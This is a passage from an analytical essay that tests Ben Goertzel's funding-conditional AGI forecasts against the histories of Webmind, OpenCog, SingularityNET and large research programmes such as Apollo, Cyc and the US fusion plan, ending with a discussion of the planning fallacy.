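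The 17-year gap is much larger than the few years that the AGI-09 respondents thought $100 billion a year would save. Their estimate of the time saved may be more reliable than their dates, since the same people gave dates with and without the money, and any general optimism or pessimism would affect both. But people who have just written down a date may be reluctant to move far from it, which would make their estimate of the time saved too low.

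The AGI-09 survey is therefore good evidence of what Goertzel's colleagues believed, and it makes it difficult to claim that AGI researchers agreed that only money was missing, but it is poor evidence of what the money would have done. Experts' dates also respond strongly to events. Between 2016 and 2022, the combined forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved only from 2061 to 2060. By the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had moved to 2047.

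## What happened when these projects did get money?

Goertzel had already run a well-funded AGI project before he made his ten-year forecasts. His company Webmind raised about $21 million between 1998 and 2001 and had 45 people working on AI at its peak. It collapsed a little over a year before it expected to finish a machine with human-level intelligence. Most of his later projects had far less money, and much of that money went to other work.

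### Webmind

The founders incorporated the company in August 1997 and at first called it Intelligenesis. Goertzel (2001) wrote the essay *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* a week after the company closed. He explains there that the founders wanted to build a thinking machine and, in the meantime, to support themselves with software that used parts of it to predict financial markets.

The money came in small amounts at first. In early 1998, one co-founder's family provided enough for a few months. A Wall Street Journal column about the company then attracted wealthy readers, whose investments lasted about six more months, and a friend's loan kept it going until a small Chicago venture capital firm invested in early 1999. More than once, money reached the bank only a couple of hours before the payroll cheques went out. Later in 1999, Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at the Swiss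 bank UBS, became chief executive and brought in money from himself and his associates. On a résumé from about 2002, Goertzel put the total at roughly $21 million.

The design treated a mind as a population of small programs, or agents, that recognise patterns in one another and in incoming data. Goertzel's first prototype, in 1994, accomplished little before it ran out of memory. A 1997 version could relate trends in the news to movements in the markets, but the team then learned that real intelligence would need billions of agents, and that spreading them over many computers was a large job. They divided the system into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and goals and feelings. During 1999 the modules outgrew the core software that connected them, and the company's Brazilian office rewrote the core from scratch.

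At least twice, Goertzel thought the Webmind team was almost finished. The second time was in late 2000, when they had written nearly all the code and felt ready to start teaching the system. At the start of 2001 they completed version 0.5, the first to combine all the modules. It had hundreds of interacting settings, which made it very difficult to tune, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. Each problem made the other worse, because finding good settings takes many experiments and a slow system allows few. Loosemore later warned that an AGI team could get stuck adjusting parameters, but this had already happened at Webmind.

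Goertzel remained confident. In March 2001, *Digital Intuition*, by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, predicted that they would finish a program that could hold highly intelligent conversations in English within one to three years, and a version that could improve its own source code one to three years after that. Goertzel admitted that these were "very gutsy claims", and that AI researchers had often made similar ones and failed to fulfil them. When Webmind Inc. announced its likely bankruptcy, it said it had scheduled the system for completion in mid-2002 and intended it to show true human-level intelligence.

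Webmind had spent eight months negotiating an investment of several million dollars with an overseas media firm, which pulled out while the two sides were arranging the transfer. Managers put together replacement funding from Siciliano's circle, but a major part of it fell through after a minor scandal involving one of the investors. The dot-com crash had already driven away many of Webmind's customers. The company closed on 2 April 2001.

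### How much of the $21 million paid for AGI?

After adjusting for inflation, Webmind raised about as much as Goertzel asked for in 2010 to build an AGI toddler. US consumer prices rose by about 27% between 2000 and 2010, so Webmind's $21 million in 2000 was worth about $27 million in 2010, slightly more than the $25 million he wanted. Webmind also spent the money faster, over about 39 months instead of the five years in his 2010 plan.

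But most of the staff did not work on general intelligence. The company had 130 employees at one point, of whom 45, or about 35%, were in the AI division. About 30 of those 45 were in Brazil, where Goertzel put labour costs at roughly a third of the American level. At that ratio, the AI division would have cost as much as 25 Americans, and the whole company, with 60 people in Brazil, as much as 90. The AI division's share would then be about 28%, or $6 million. This estimate is not Goertzel's, and it assumes that the peak staffing was typical and that other costs were divided in the same way as salaries.

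Six million dollars over 39 months is about $1.8 million a year, or $2.3 million at 2010 prices. So the AI division's annual budget was probably at least as large as the smallest ones Goertzel later proposed ($1.5 million in 2008 and $2 million in 2010), but the money lasted little more than three years.

### Would five years have been enough?

One could defend Webmind's forecast by arguing that the company was well funded only briefly. In its first year, according to Goertzel, the company was often unsure whether it could meet the next payroll. It was more secure from early 1999, which leaves about two good years. Goertzel later wished he had raised enough at the start for five years, as chip design companies sometimes do. Five years of funding from early 1998 would have lasted until early 2003, past the scheduled completion date.

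His account also shows that money was not always the limit. In early 1999 the founders accepted less than the venture capitalists wanted to invest, because they expected revenue soon and thought it would be easy to raise more later. Goertzel also concluded that there had not really been any way to speed up work on the thinking machine. The team had gone partway down many dead ends and had to back out, which he regarded as normal in creative research. More money would have given them more time to find the dead ends, but he did not think they could have avoided them.

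In April 2001, Goertzel thought the machine was three-quarters finished, and compared the team to engineers who had built a rocket and only needed to put on the nose cone. His later estimates make this hard to believe. In 2007 and again in 2010, he put his implementation of the design at about 40%. That software was largely new, so the lower figure doesn't mean the team had gone backwards. But *What would it take to move rapidly* (Goertzel, 2010) describes CogPrime as the same design he had been refining since about 1996, and by then he wanted 33 people for five years just to reach the level of a toddler. If that was a realistic estimate in 2010, it is very unlikely that Webmind was fifteen months from human-level AI in 2001.

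The comparison is stronger evidence against Goertzel's dates than against his design. Webmind's team learned a lot, and he could reasonably claim that a second attempt would avoid many of the first one's mistakes. But in 2000, after three years of watching the work take longer than he expected, he had also been sure that the design was final and the engineering basically done.

### Half a million dollars for a baby mind

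Fewer than half of the AI staff carried on without pay. They formed a non-profit organisation, the Real AI Institute, and appealed for $500,000 by the end of August 2001. With that money, they expected to launch a "baby digital mind" on their website by the end of March 2002. It would cover a year's living expenses for Goertzel and Pei Wang in the United States and twelve engineers and scientists in Brazil, at about $36,000 each. They planned to ask for more in early 2002.

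A baby mind and an AGI toddler are similar goals, so their prices can be compared. The $25 million that Goertzel requested in 2010 was fifty times the 2001 appeal, and even his cheapest version, at $10 million, was twenty times as much. The earlier figure was based on people working for little more than their rent and food, and on much of the thinking being already done. Lower salaries explain only part of the gap, because at $130,000 each, his 2010 rate, the fourteen people would have cost $1.8 million for the year.

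The team were starting over in C and Java, with a much more efficient structure. After two months they had reproduced about a third of the core. Goertzel (2001) says in *Cognitive Bioscience*, an email to possible investors, that three people had done this. At the same speed, the three would have finished the core in another four months, with time left before the deadline. But Webmind's most serious problems had appeared only when all the modules ran together.

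The Real AI Institute almost certainly did not raise the $500,000. By 23 June, Goertzel had concluded from preliminary inquiries that investors would be much easier to find for a biotechnology company than for pure research, and he was concentrating on the company. He told investors that those working for free "need to eat". The institute could accept only cheques by post, and its paperwork for tax-deductible donations was incomplete. The fund-raising section of Goertzel's résumé from about 2002 lists the $21 million for Webmind and several small research grants, but nothing for the institute.

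One grant of $100,000 came from the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who went to jail in 2008 for sex offences. His foundation paid for a one-year fellowship for Goertzel at the University of New Mexico. Vashon Beachcomber's *After Epstein* (2026) reports that Goertzel recalled the fellowship helping to keep his work going and his rent paid. The grant was a fifth of what the institute had requested and supported one of the fourteen people.

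The institute did not produce its baby mind by March 2002, and Goertzel was still trying to fund one in 2010. The team never had the $500,000 it appealed for, so the failure doesn't show that the sum would have been too little. Webmind is a better test of his judgement, since its AI staff had been paid for three years when he called the machine three-quarters complete.

### Selling narrow AI to pay for AGI

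Goertzel's new plan was to sell software for analysing genes and proteins and spend the profits on AGI. He wanted $1 million, expected the company to be profitable within about a year, and forecast revenue of $20 million to $80 million or more in 2003. The résumé from about 2002 still lists the company, by then called Biomind, as "an as-yet unfunded startup venture".

His other company, Novamente, earned money from customers. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) describes him leading a team there that included 15 programmers and scientists, about half the size of his 2010 team. But at the time of the talk published in 2007, only three people were working full time on the AGI system, and they mostly built the parts that customers' projects needed rather than the parts that would have been a better foundation for AGI.

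Voss tried to avoid this by keeping research and business apart. He had already listed a software company on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, sold it, and then spent about ten years studying intelligence. Emerj's interview with him, *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, describes how his next company spent five years building a general "intelligence engine" and then used it to automate telephone calls for businesses. He sold this service through a company called Smart Action.

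Voss found that commercial pressure led developers away from general intelligence. Writing human knowledge directly into a program is quicker and cheaper than having the program learn it, so a developer with customers to satisfy keeps taking that shortcut. Each shortcut improves the product but makes the program less general. Voss therefore used the telephone business to fund a separate research company, AGI Innovations. He later founded Aigo, which sold conversational assistants to businesses, and again combined products with AGI research, though he had found this difficult before.

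Voss had said only that funding should be "sufficient", so what he earned can't be compared with a specific sum. His explanation shows why company revenue is a poor measure of AGI funding. A business can take in several million dollars a year from an AGI researcher's software and spend nearly all of it on customers. The researcher also faces a difficult choice, because the business has to stay narrow enough to make sales while earning enough to pay for a laboratory that sells nothing.

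The interviewer mentioned that Voss had discussed timelines of 18 months and three years for near-human AI with practical uses, but did not treat either as a firm forecast. Voss now had to earn for himself the money that his earlier forecast had depended on.

### OpenCog's grants

OpenCog got closer to ordinary research funding. In October 2010, when Goertzel published his $25 million budget, he also reported that he had almost certainly secured two years of funding for a handful of people to work full time on an application of OpenCog. This became the OpenCog Hong Kong project. Students at Xiamen University in China were also using OpenCog to control robots, and Novamente could pay for small improvements to the software.

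If a handful means five people, the Hong Kong money paid for ten person-years of work. Goertzel's budget would have paid for 33 people for five years, or 165 person-years, so the funded project was about 6% of that size. Because it was an application, the share of work that went towards AGI was smaller still, although he described this one as "fairly AGI-ish".

The Hong Kong government later gave more grants, on the condition that private donors also contributed. *Goertzel vs Epstein*, a post Goertzel wrote in early 2026, lists three donations from Epstein that met this condition: $20,000 in 2013, $45,000 in 2014 and $35,000 in 2015. If the government gave ten times as much as Epstein, which is only a guess to give a sense of scale, its three grants came to $1 million, the amount the 2010 team would have spent in ten weeks. These grants were also for applications of OpenCog.

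By the same list, Epstein gave Goertzel's projects $360,000, with $100,000 in 2001 and $260,000 between 2009 and 2016. Elsewhere in the post, Goertzel says that only about $100,000 came after Epstein's sentencing in 2008, which doesn't match the list. The total is less than three of the 2010 salaries, spread over about fifteen years, and it includes money for conferences, an AI laboratory in Ethiopia and longevity research. About $50,000 supported six months' work on Goertzel's two-volume book about the design. He says he approached hundreds of funders over the decades and regrets dealing with Epstein.

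From 2011 to 2015, Goertzel was also chief scientist of Aidyia, a hedge fund that used AI to trade. Under the 2010 plan, he was to coordinate the AGI team, and a project with so little money could not easily have replaced him.

Despite its small budget, OpenCog published a roadmap that gave 2019 to 2021 as the date for "Full-On Human Level AGI", about ten years ahead. The people building the system were less certain. One developer, asked whether AGI within a decade was an extraordinary claim, put the chance at about 12%. A colleague on the Hong Kong project thought it was unlikely to take more than about twenty years with adequate funding, but said nobody could realistically estimate the exact number. Both were more cautious than Goertzel had been in 2009.

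OpenCog did not reach the milestone. In 2020, midway through the period the roadmap had set aside for human-level AGI, Goertzel's team was building a new version of the software called OpenCog Hyperon. The project had never had anything like the 2010 budget, so its supporters could blame the lack of money. But the team knew how little money it had when it published the roadmap's schedule.

### SingularityNET

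A shortage of money is harder to blame in the case of SingularityNET. Goertzel founded it in 2017 as a platform where AI programs run on many computers around the world without a central owner. That December it raised $36 million by selling its own digital tokens. This was more than the five-year budget of $25 million from 2010, and more than the $30 million that a decade at his 2009 price would have cost.

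However, the buyers were paying for the platform, a market where strangers can offer AI programs to one another. It needed its own software and was a different product from a single general intelligence. Goertzel saw the two as complementary, and a network of cooperating programs might eventually contribute to AGI. But a team building the network would be doing different work from the team of 33 that he described in 2010, even if it cost the same.

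Less than three years after the token sale, Goertzel was again giving a date that depended on whether his AGI project could attract "reasonable funding". Either most of the $36 million had gone elsewhere or the project now needed more money. According to TechRadar's *Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad*, SingularityNET offered outside developers more than $1 million in grants for beneficial AGI in 2024. At the salaries in Goertzel's 2010 budget, $1 million pays about eight people for a year, and grants to many separate developers don't create the concentrated team he had said was missing.

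### From more money to the right design

During the 2010s, large companies began to spend heavily on general AI, so it became much harder to argue that nobody was paying for it. Goertzel's forecasts changed too.

| Year | Time to human-level AI | Dates implied | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Less than 10 years | By 2028 | None stated |
| 2020 | 5 to 20 years | 2025 to 2040 | None stated |
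| 2020 | 5 to 7 years, "fairly likely" | 2025 to 2027 | Reasonable funding for his TrueAGI project |
| 2024 | 3 to 5 years | 2027 to 2029 | None stated |

The 2018 forecast comes from a conference in Prague, where Goertzel repeated his old argument about integration, saying that researchers already had the core algorithms and needed to connect them differently. Robitzski also reports, in *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, that 37% of respondents to a poll at the conference expected human-level AI within ten years, so Goertzel's date was much less unusual there than it had been in 2006. In a light-hearted final round, he chose 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday, and said he would delay human-level AI until then to have a great party.

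By 2020, Goertzel had to explain why well-funded laboratories had not built AGI. Mind Matters raised the question in a report on his interview with Forbes, noting that Google, which owns DeepMind, and Microsoft, which backs OpenAI, had plenty of money and could build whatever computers they needed. Goertzel answered that they were using up their resources on "intellectual dead ends". On this view, general funding for AGI was no longer enough, and the money had to go to a suitable design, such as his.

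This was partly a change in his view and partly something he had always believed. His 2008 estimate and 2010 budget were both for his own design, and he never promised that any well-funded team would succeed. But his 2020 date for powerful AGI had required only a concerted effort to fund the field, and the companies went beyond that, at least in the money they spent. If their work didn't count because they had chosen the wrong approach, the earlier forecast had depended on the approach as well as the funding.

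The two forecasts from 2020 also suggest that funding for his team had become less important to the date. Both ranges start at five years, so funding would not have brought the earliest date forward, but would mainly have ruled out later ones. In 2009, the same kind of comparison put the time saved by funding at ten to twenty years.

Four years later his forecast no longer depended on his own project. He told TechRadar that human-level AGI would probably arrive in three to five years, and noted that this roughly matched Kurzweil's date of 2029. He had once feared that investors who read Kurzweil would wait until 2025 to invest. They invested sooner, but mostly in other people's designs.

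Goertzel had also softened his view of those designs, and now thought that large language models could be part of an AGI, alongside logical reasoning and a creative process based on evolutionary learning. This combination is close to CogPrime with a language model added. In 2026 he wrote that the mainstream had slowly begun to catch up with parts of his thinking.

Voss made a similar argument in 2023, when he and a co-author wrote that DeepMind and other large efforts were only nominally working on AGI, and that focused AGI development had still not been well funded. They thought purely statistical methods were unlikely to achieve AGI. In Voss's view, then, the billions spent on general AI had not met the original condition of proper funding.

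### DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind and OpenAI had much of what the AGI researchers had asked for, whatever their designs. Each hired a large full-time staff and said openly that its goal was general intelligence. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015.

DeepMind and OpenAI had much larger budgets than the one Goertzel had requested. DeepMind spent about $442 million in 2017, or about 88 times the $5 million a year he had asked for. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its expenses, which puts its total at about $32 million. That is more than Goertzel had wanted for five years.

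The share of spending that went to computing also rose. Goertzel's 2010 plan left at most 14% for hardware and an office combined. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion for research and training. The AGI researchers had imagined a very different laboratory, in which salaries were the main expense and an ordinary cluster was enough.

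OpenAI's route also reduced the conflict between products and research that had troubled Webmind, Novamente and Voss. Customers wanted access to the general language model itself, so making the model more capable across many tasks also improved the product. Webmind had to build its market predictor and text classifier separately, because the main system was too slow to use in them.

### Do the systems of 2026 count as AGI?

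Ten years after its founding, in 2020, DeepMind had not built a system generally accepted as human-level AI. OpenAI reached ten years in December 2025, and by then whether human-level AI existed depended more on the definition. Some researchers think the best general systems already qualify, while others point to abilities they still lack.

In his 2026 post, Goertzel says that modern language models, and related models that control robots, are "not yet AGI", though he thinks they would pass the IQ tests he once proposed for AI. He recalls that Epstein was interested in such tests, and that he himself devised a scheme for giving adapted children's tests to programs and robots, which nobody funded. Even then, he worried that a knowledgeable system could do well on the tests without the intelligence they were supposed to measure.

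He told TechRadar in 2024 that ChatGPT doesn't know who it is or whom it is talking to, and doesn't try to form a bond with that person. The AGI he wants is an embodied agent that understands itself and others and pursues goals in the world. A developer could test the requirements that concern what a system can do, but better test results might never satisfy those that concern what kind of thing it is.

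People disagree about whether the leading systems of 2026 meet the definition that he and Pennachin gave in 2007. The systems clearly solve varied problems in different domains, as the definition requires. The disagreement is mostly about whether they also control themselves and keep learning, because a language model does most of its learning before anyone uses it, and people differ over how much of what it does afterwards counts as learning.

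It is harder to say whether anyone has built the AGI toddler, Goertzel's intermediate goal. A system that passes children's IQ tests has some of a small child's abilities and, in many subjects, far more knowledge than any adult. Other laboratories have arguably passed this goal already if it is judged mainly by test results. But Goertzel wanted a toddler that acted in a virtual world or a robot body and that people could then teach, so he could argue that nobody has built it yet.

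## How have other large research promises with ten-year dates turned out?

Goertzel never had the steadily funded team he asked for, so his own projects can't show what such a team would have achieved. Another way to judge his forecast is to look at other large research programmes whose leaders named a date. Forecasters call a set of similar past cases like this a reference class.

Of the six programmes below, the Manhattan Project and Apollo reached their goals roughly on schedule. Japan's Fifth Generation project, Cyc and Europe's Human Brain Project received substantial support, but none produced the machine intelligence or simulated brain that people had hoped for. The American fusion programme never got the budget its dates depended on. Sums are in the money of the day unless the table gives another year.

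| Programme | Promised | Delivered | Date set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About $148 million | $2.2 billion | 1944 | Bomb tested in July 1945 |
| Apollo | $7–9 billion for five years of the wider space effort | $19.4 billion over 14 years | End of the 1960s | Moon landing in July 1969 |
| Fifth Generation | No fixed total; budgets set in stages | ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) | 1992 | Working parallel computers, little commercial use |
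| Cyc | 350 person-years (1986 estimate) | About 100 person-years by 1995 | 1994 | Large knowledge base, no general common sense |
| Human Brain Project | About €1.2 billion | About €600 million | 2019 (Markram's claim); 2023 (end of project) | Brain atlases and software, no simulated human brain |
| US fusion plan | About $15 billion (1978 dollars) | About a fifth of the planned budget in 1990 | 1998 in the main version | No demonstration power plant |

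### The bomb and the Moon

People who think money can buy a technical revolution usually point to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but the Manhattan Project cost about fifteen times its original estimate. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a comparison written for the US Congress, puts that estimate at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion. It succeeded partly because the government kept paying. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what was essentially a "blank check" for a project they knew almost nothing about. If Goertzel's $25 million budget had been too low by the same factor, his AGI toddler would have cost about $370 million.

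Physicists worked out the basic physics of the atomic bomb early. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. Their figure was too low, but other physicists could check the reasoning. A team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, the same month that President Roosevelt gave final approval to build a bomb.

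A lot of hard research remained. Nobody knew which fuel would be easier to make, so the Army built plants for both uranium and plutonium. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos discovered that their simplest plutonium design would not work and reorganised the laboratory around a different one. But the scientists could measure how much fuel the plants produced and test many parts of a bomb separately, so they found such problems in time to respond.

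Apollo's planners also started from settled theory. They could use Newton's mechanics to calculate how fast a spacecraft had to travel to reach the Moon, and a Soviet rocket had already put a man in orbit when President Kennedy set the goal in May 1961. The planners did not know whether astronauts could join two spacecraft in orbit, or whether the Moon's surface would support a lander. NASA answered both questions in 1966, when the crew of Gemini 8 docked with another spacecraft and the robot probe Surveyor 1 landed softly on the Moon.

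In a 2010 blog post, *Could a new "Manhattan Project" produce radically new energy sources?*, the commentator Fabius Maximus describes both programmes as narrowly focused engineering projects whose underlying science was already well developed. That is broadly right, though it understates the research involved.

Stine adds that each programme had a single clear goal and that the government was the customer, so neither the bomb nor the lunar lander had to make money. American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis had neither advantage. It cost $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo's $98 billion, and its goals sometimes conflicted. AGI looked more like energy research, because researchers did not agree on what would count as success and Goertzel's companies had to please customers.

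### Fifth Generation, Cyc and the Human Brain Project

In 1982, Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers for "knowledge information processing". The computers would use logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion and the staff at around 100 young engineers. That is about seventeen times the money and three times the people in Goertzel's 2010 budget.

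According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the managers divided the work into three stages and used the results of each to set the detailed plan and budget for the next. The engineers first built machines that reasoned one step at a time, then machines that worked on many steps at once, and finally software and applications for them.

Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had written about the project's goals ten years earlier, judged that it had reached its technological targets. But he had hoped its applications would prove the approach superior and lead to commercial products, and they showed only that it was practical. He thought this was partly because the engineers had had too little time to work on applications, but more because they had developed them in an artificial setting, away from the people who might need them.

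Whether the FGCS project failed depends on which goal it is judged against. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) wrote that the public had mistaken a broad vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. He put the economic impact at "probably close to zero" but thought it unfair to judge basic research that way so soon, and he expected large benefits eventually. Watkins, citing a June 1992 New York Times article, says the project also trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science.

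The engineers met clear intermediate goals by building fast machines for logical reasoning, but nobody had established that such machines would lead to general intelligence. This is worrying for an AGI funder, because a milestone is useful only if reaching it makes the final goal more likely.

Lenat's Cyc project, begun in 1984, was also meant to take ten years. In 1986 he estimated that it would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. In a 1995 article he reported that his team had written about a million axioms, or basic statements, by hand in about 100 person-years. On those figures, the team wrote four times as many statements as planned with less than a third of the labour. A "rule" and an "axiom" can differ in size, so the two counts may not be strictly comparable, but slow work was clearly not the main problem.

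Lenat expected that by the mid-1990s his system, Cyc, would know enough to learn most of the rest by reading. It didn't, and his company was still adding knowledge by hand long afterwards. The work was easy to divide, because one person could write about cooking while another wrote about money. But nobody knew how many statements common sense requires, or whether written statements are enough, so the number already written was a poor measure of how much work remained.

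The Human Brain Project began with a claim very similar to Goertzel's. In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said at a TED conference in Oxford that a human brain could be built within ten years. The European Union adopted his project in 2013 and planned for it to cost about €1.2 billion over a decade, much of it from member states and partner institutions. The project received about half that.

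In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter criticising the Human Brain Project's narrow aims and its management. A mediation committee recommended changes, and Markram lost his leadership position. In 2015 his group published its simulation of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, or roughly 2.8 million times as many, and differs from a rat's brain in other ways too.

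Markram could fairly say that he got only half the money and then lost control of how the project spent it, but twice the money would not have closed a gap of that size. Larger computers would have solved only part of the problem, because nobody had mapped the connections of a human brain and neuroscientists disagreed about how much detail a simulation needs. Markram's team could test its model by checking whether the simulated cells fired like real ones in a rat, but this didn't show that a larger version would think.

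### A fusion plan with five budgets

The American fusion plan of 1976 is the closest match in form to Goertzel's forecasts, because its planners made the date depend explicitly on money. A fusion reactor would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* set out five versions of the programme, called Logics. The costs below cover the period from 1978 until the first demonstration power plant starts up.

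| Logic | Pace | Demonstration plant | Total cost (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary steady level | Might never come | None given |
| II | Moderately expanding | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The total cost falls from Logic II to Logic IV because a faster programme has fewer years of running costs. Only Logic V, which builds many facilities side by side, costs much more. Even with every reasonable request met at once, ERDA's planners allowed about fourteen years. Engineers have to build and run a test reactor before they can properly design the next one.

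ERDA also separated the effect of funding from the effect of research results. Under Logic III, which fixed the level of funding, good early results with tokamaks (doughnut-shaped magnetic containers for hot gas) would bring the plant forward to 1995, and poor ones would delay it to 2005. If the results were worse still, ERDA would reassess the whole approach in 1982, and it set no date for the plant in that case. Goertzel's 2010 plan allowed for delays, but it didn't include a case in which the research showed that the design was wrong.

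The hydrogen bomb had shown that fusion worked, but it was uncertain whether a reactor could hold the gas together long enough to produce more energy than it used. ERDA could express this requirement as a number, the density of the gas multiplied by the time it keeps its heat, and experimenters could measure how close each machine came. The federal auditor nevertheless warned that the country should not look to fusion to solve its near-term or mid-term energy problems (GAO 1979).

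Congress endorsed the goal in a 1980 law that called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort, but the government never carried it out. In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, Dean (2004), who had chaired the group that planned the 1976 programme, blames the end of the energy crisis and the budget cuts that followed. The United States built the first large machine in the plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, but none of the major ones meant to follow it.

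Figures from the two documents give an estimate of the shortfall, though neither document compares them. Logic III called for $746 million in 1990, in 1978 dollars. Dean gives the actual 1990 budget as $318 million. Consumer prices had doubled since 1978, so this was worth about $160 million in 1978 dollars, or 21% of what Logic III required and about a quarter of the $613 million in the slower Logic II.

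The part of the plan that was built worked fairly well. By the mid-1990s the American machine and its European counterpart had each come close to breaking even. Together they had shown that a tokamak could produce over ten million watts of fusion power, though only for a few seconds. Columbia Engineering's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* argues that the programme stagnated for twenty years because it lacked investment, not because the physics was impossible. Dean ran an association that promotes fusion, and Columbia Engineering has a fusion programme, so both have an interest in that explanation.

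However, the Japanese research funder JST says current scientific knowledge is still not enough to foresee fusion as a practical source of continuous power. If the United States had paid for a plant, it might have had one in 1998, or it might have spent $15 billion and learned why tokamaks are hard to run without getting a working plant. Because it did not, the plan cannot be counted as a success or as a failed forecast.

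### When does money set the pace?

These cases suggest that money sets the pace when researchers know the principle and can divide the remaining work. A simple model shows why both conditions matter:

T = S + W/N

Here T is the time to completion in years, and W is the number of person-years of work that N people can share. S is the time needed however many people there are, because they have to wait for a discovery or for the result of one experiment before starting the next. Adding staff reduces W/N but not S.

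Goertzel's 2010 plan called for 165 person-years of work. If S is zero, Novamente's three full-time people would need 55 years and a team of 33 would need five. If S is 20 years, because finding a missing idea takes that long whatever the budget, three people would need 75 years and 33 would need 25. The larger team would still finish 50 years sooner, so the money could be an excellent investment even though the five-year forecast would be badly wrong. These figures are only an illustration.

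Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because they have to learn the system and coordinate with everybody else. A team of three has three pairs of people who may need to talk, while a team of 33 has 528. The parts of Goertzel's design had to share unfinished work. This made a single team necessary, but it also made the work harder to divide, because the programmers could not simply have built the parts separately.

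In the three AI and brain projects, money mainly paid for work that people already knew how to divide up. Japan got parallel computers, Lenat got his axioms, and European neuroscientists got atlases and shared software. These results were useful, but none of the projects produced the missing idea on schedule. McCarthy, who had asked for the Einsteins first, would have predicted much the same result.

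A sceptic could object that the proposition can explain any outcome in hindsight. Because the bomb worked, we say that the principle behind it was known, but in 1939 Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could separate enough uranium to make one. In 1984 Lenat thought he knew the principle his own project needed. The proposition is useful to a funder only if there is some way to apply it in advance.

One sign that money is likely to produce a result by a set date is that accepted theory lets an outsider calculate what the finished device must do and measure how far the current one falls short. Frisch and Peierls could do that for uranium, NASA's engineers for rocket speed, and ERDA for hot gas. Lenat had no theory of how many axioms were enough, Markram had none of how much detail a brain simulation needs, and Goertzel had no equation for how much intelligence cognitive synergy would produce. By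 this test, CogPrime belongs with Cyc and the Human Brain Project, where money was less likely to produce the result on schedule.

### Six hand-picked cases

Six cases are a very small, non-random sample. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are on the list because their success made them famous. A different choice of cases would give a different impression. The Human Genome Project finished in 2003, two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and for slightly less than its planned $3 billion. President Nixon's "war on cancer", which began in 1971, had generous funding but did not deliver the cure many people expected.

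The list also omits programmes closely related to the ones it includes. Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* describes the US government's Strategic Computing Initiative as a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, and the two programmes together as a decade of unprecedented investment in computing. According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, American companies also formed a research consortium in response to Japan. Lenat began Cyc at that consortium. Cyc and the Fifth Generation project therefore came from the same wave of enthusiasm for writing knowledge down as logic, and they provide less evidence than two independent cases would.

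People may also exaggerate past failures by remembering predictions that nobody made. One of the best-known predictions in AI comes from a 1970 Life magazine article, which quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied saying it and that the article contains many obvious errors.

The failure of all three AI and brain projects is a good reason to doubt that ambitious projects of this kind typically succeed 80% of the time, the probability Goertzel gave in 2009. At that rate, the chance of three failures in a row would be 0.2^3, or 0.8%. At a 30% success rate, it would be 0.7^3, or 34%. But three cases are too few to distinguish a 30% chance of success from a 3% chance. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that all three projects aimed at something as ambitious as AGI, which Bibel would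 dispute for the Fifth Generation project.

### Forecasts by people who want the money

Markram, Lenat and Goertzel all made their forecasts while seeking support for their projects. Such forecasts tend to be too optimistic, and only one of the two standard explanations for this involves dishonesty.

In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. People imagine the steps of their plan going well and pay too little attention to past cases. Kahneman later recalled leading a team that expected to write a school textbook in about two years. When he asked an expert in the group how long comparable teams had taken, the expert realised that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed at least seven years. The team continued anyway and finished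 after eight years.

People with nothing to sell also underestimate how long their work will take. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of 49 days.

The second explanation is strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately understate costs or overstate benefits to get a project approved. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, argued for it with Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl in a 2002 article subtitled "Error or Lie?". They compared estimated and actual costs for 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels. Nearly nine in ten had cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28%. Estimates had not improved in seventy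 years. They argued that honest mistakes would go in both directions and would shrink as planners gained experience.

Their argument has gaps. The planning fallacy also pushes errors in one direction, and the students had presumably handed in late work before. Selection can also produce overruns without any bias. If several honest teams estimate a cost and the funder chooses the cheapest bid, the winner will often be a team that guessed too low. The same could happen among AGI researchers, because the ones who start companies and ask for money are those who think the goal is ten years away rather than fifty.

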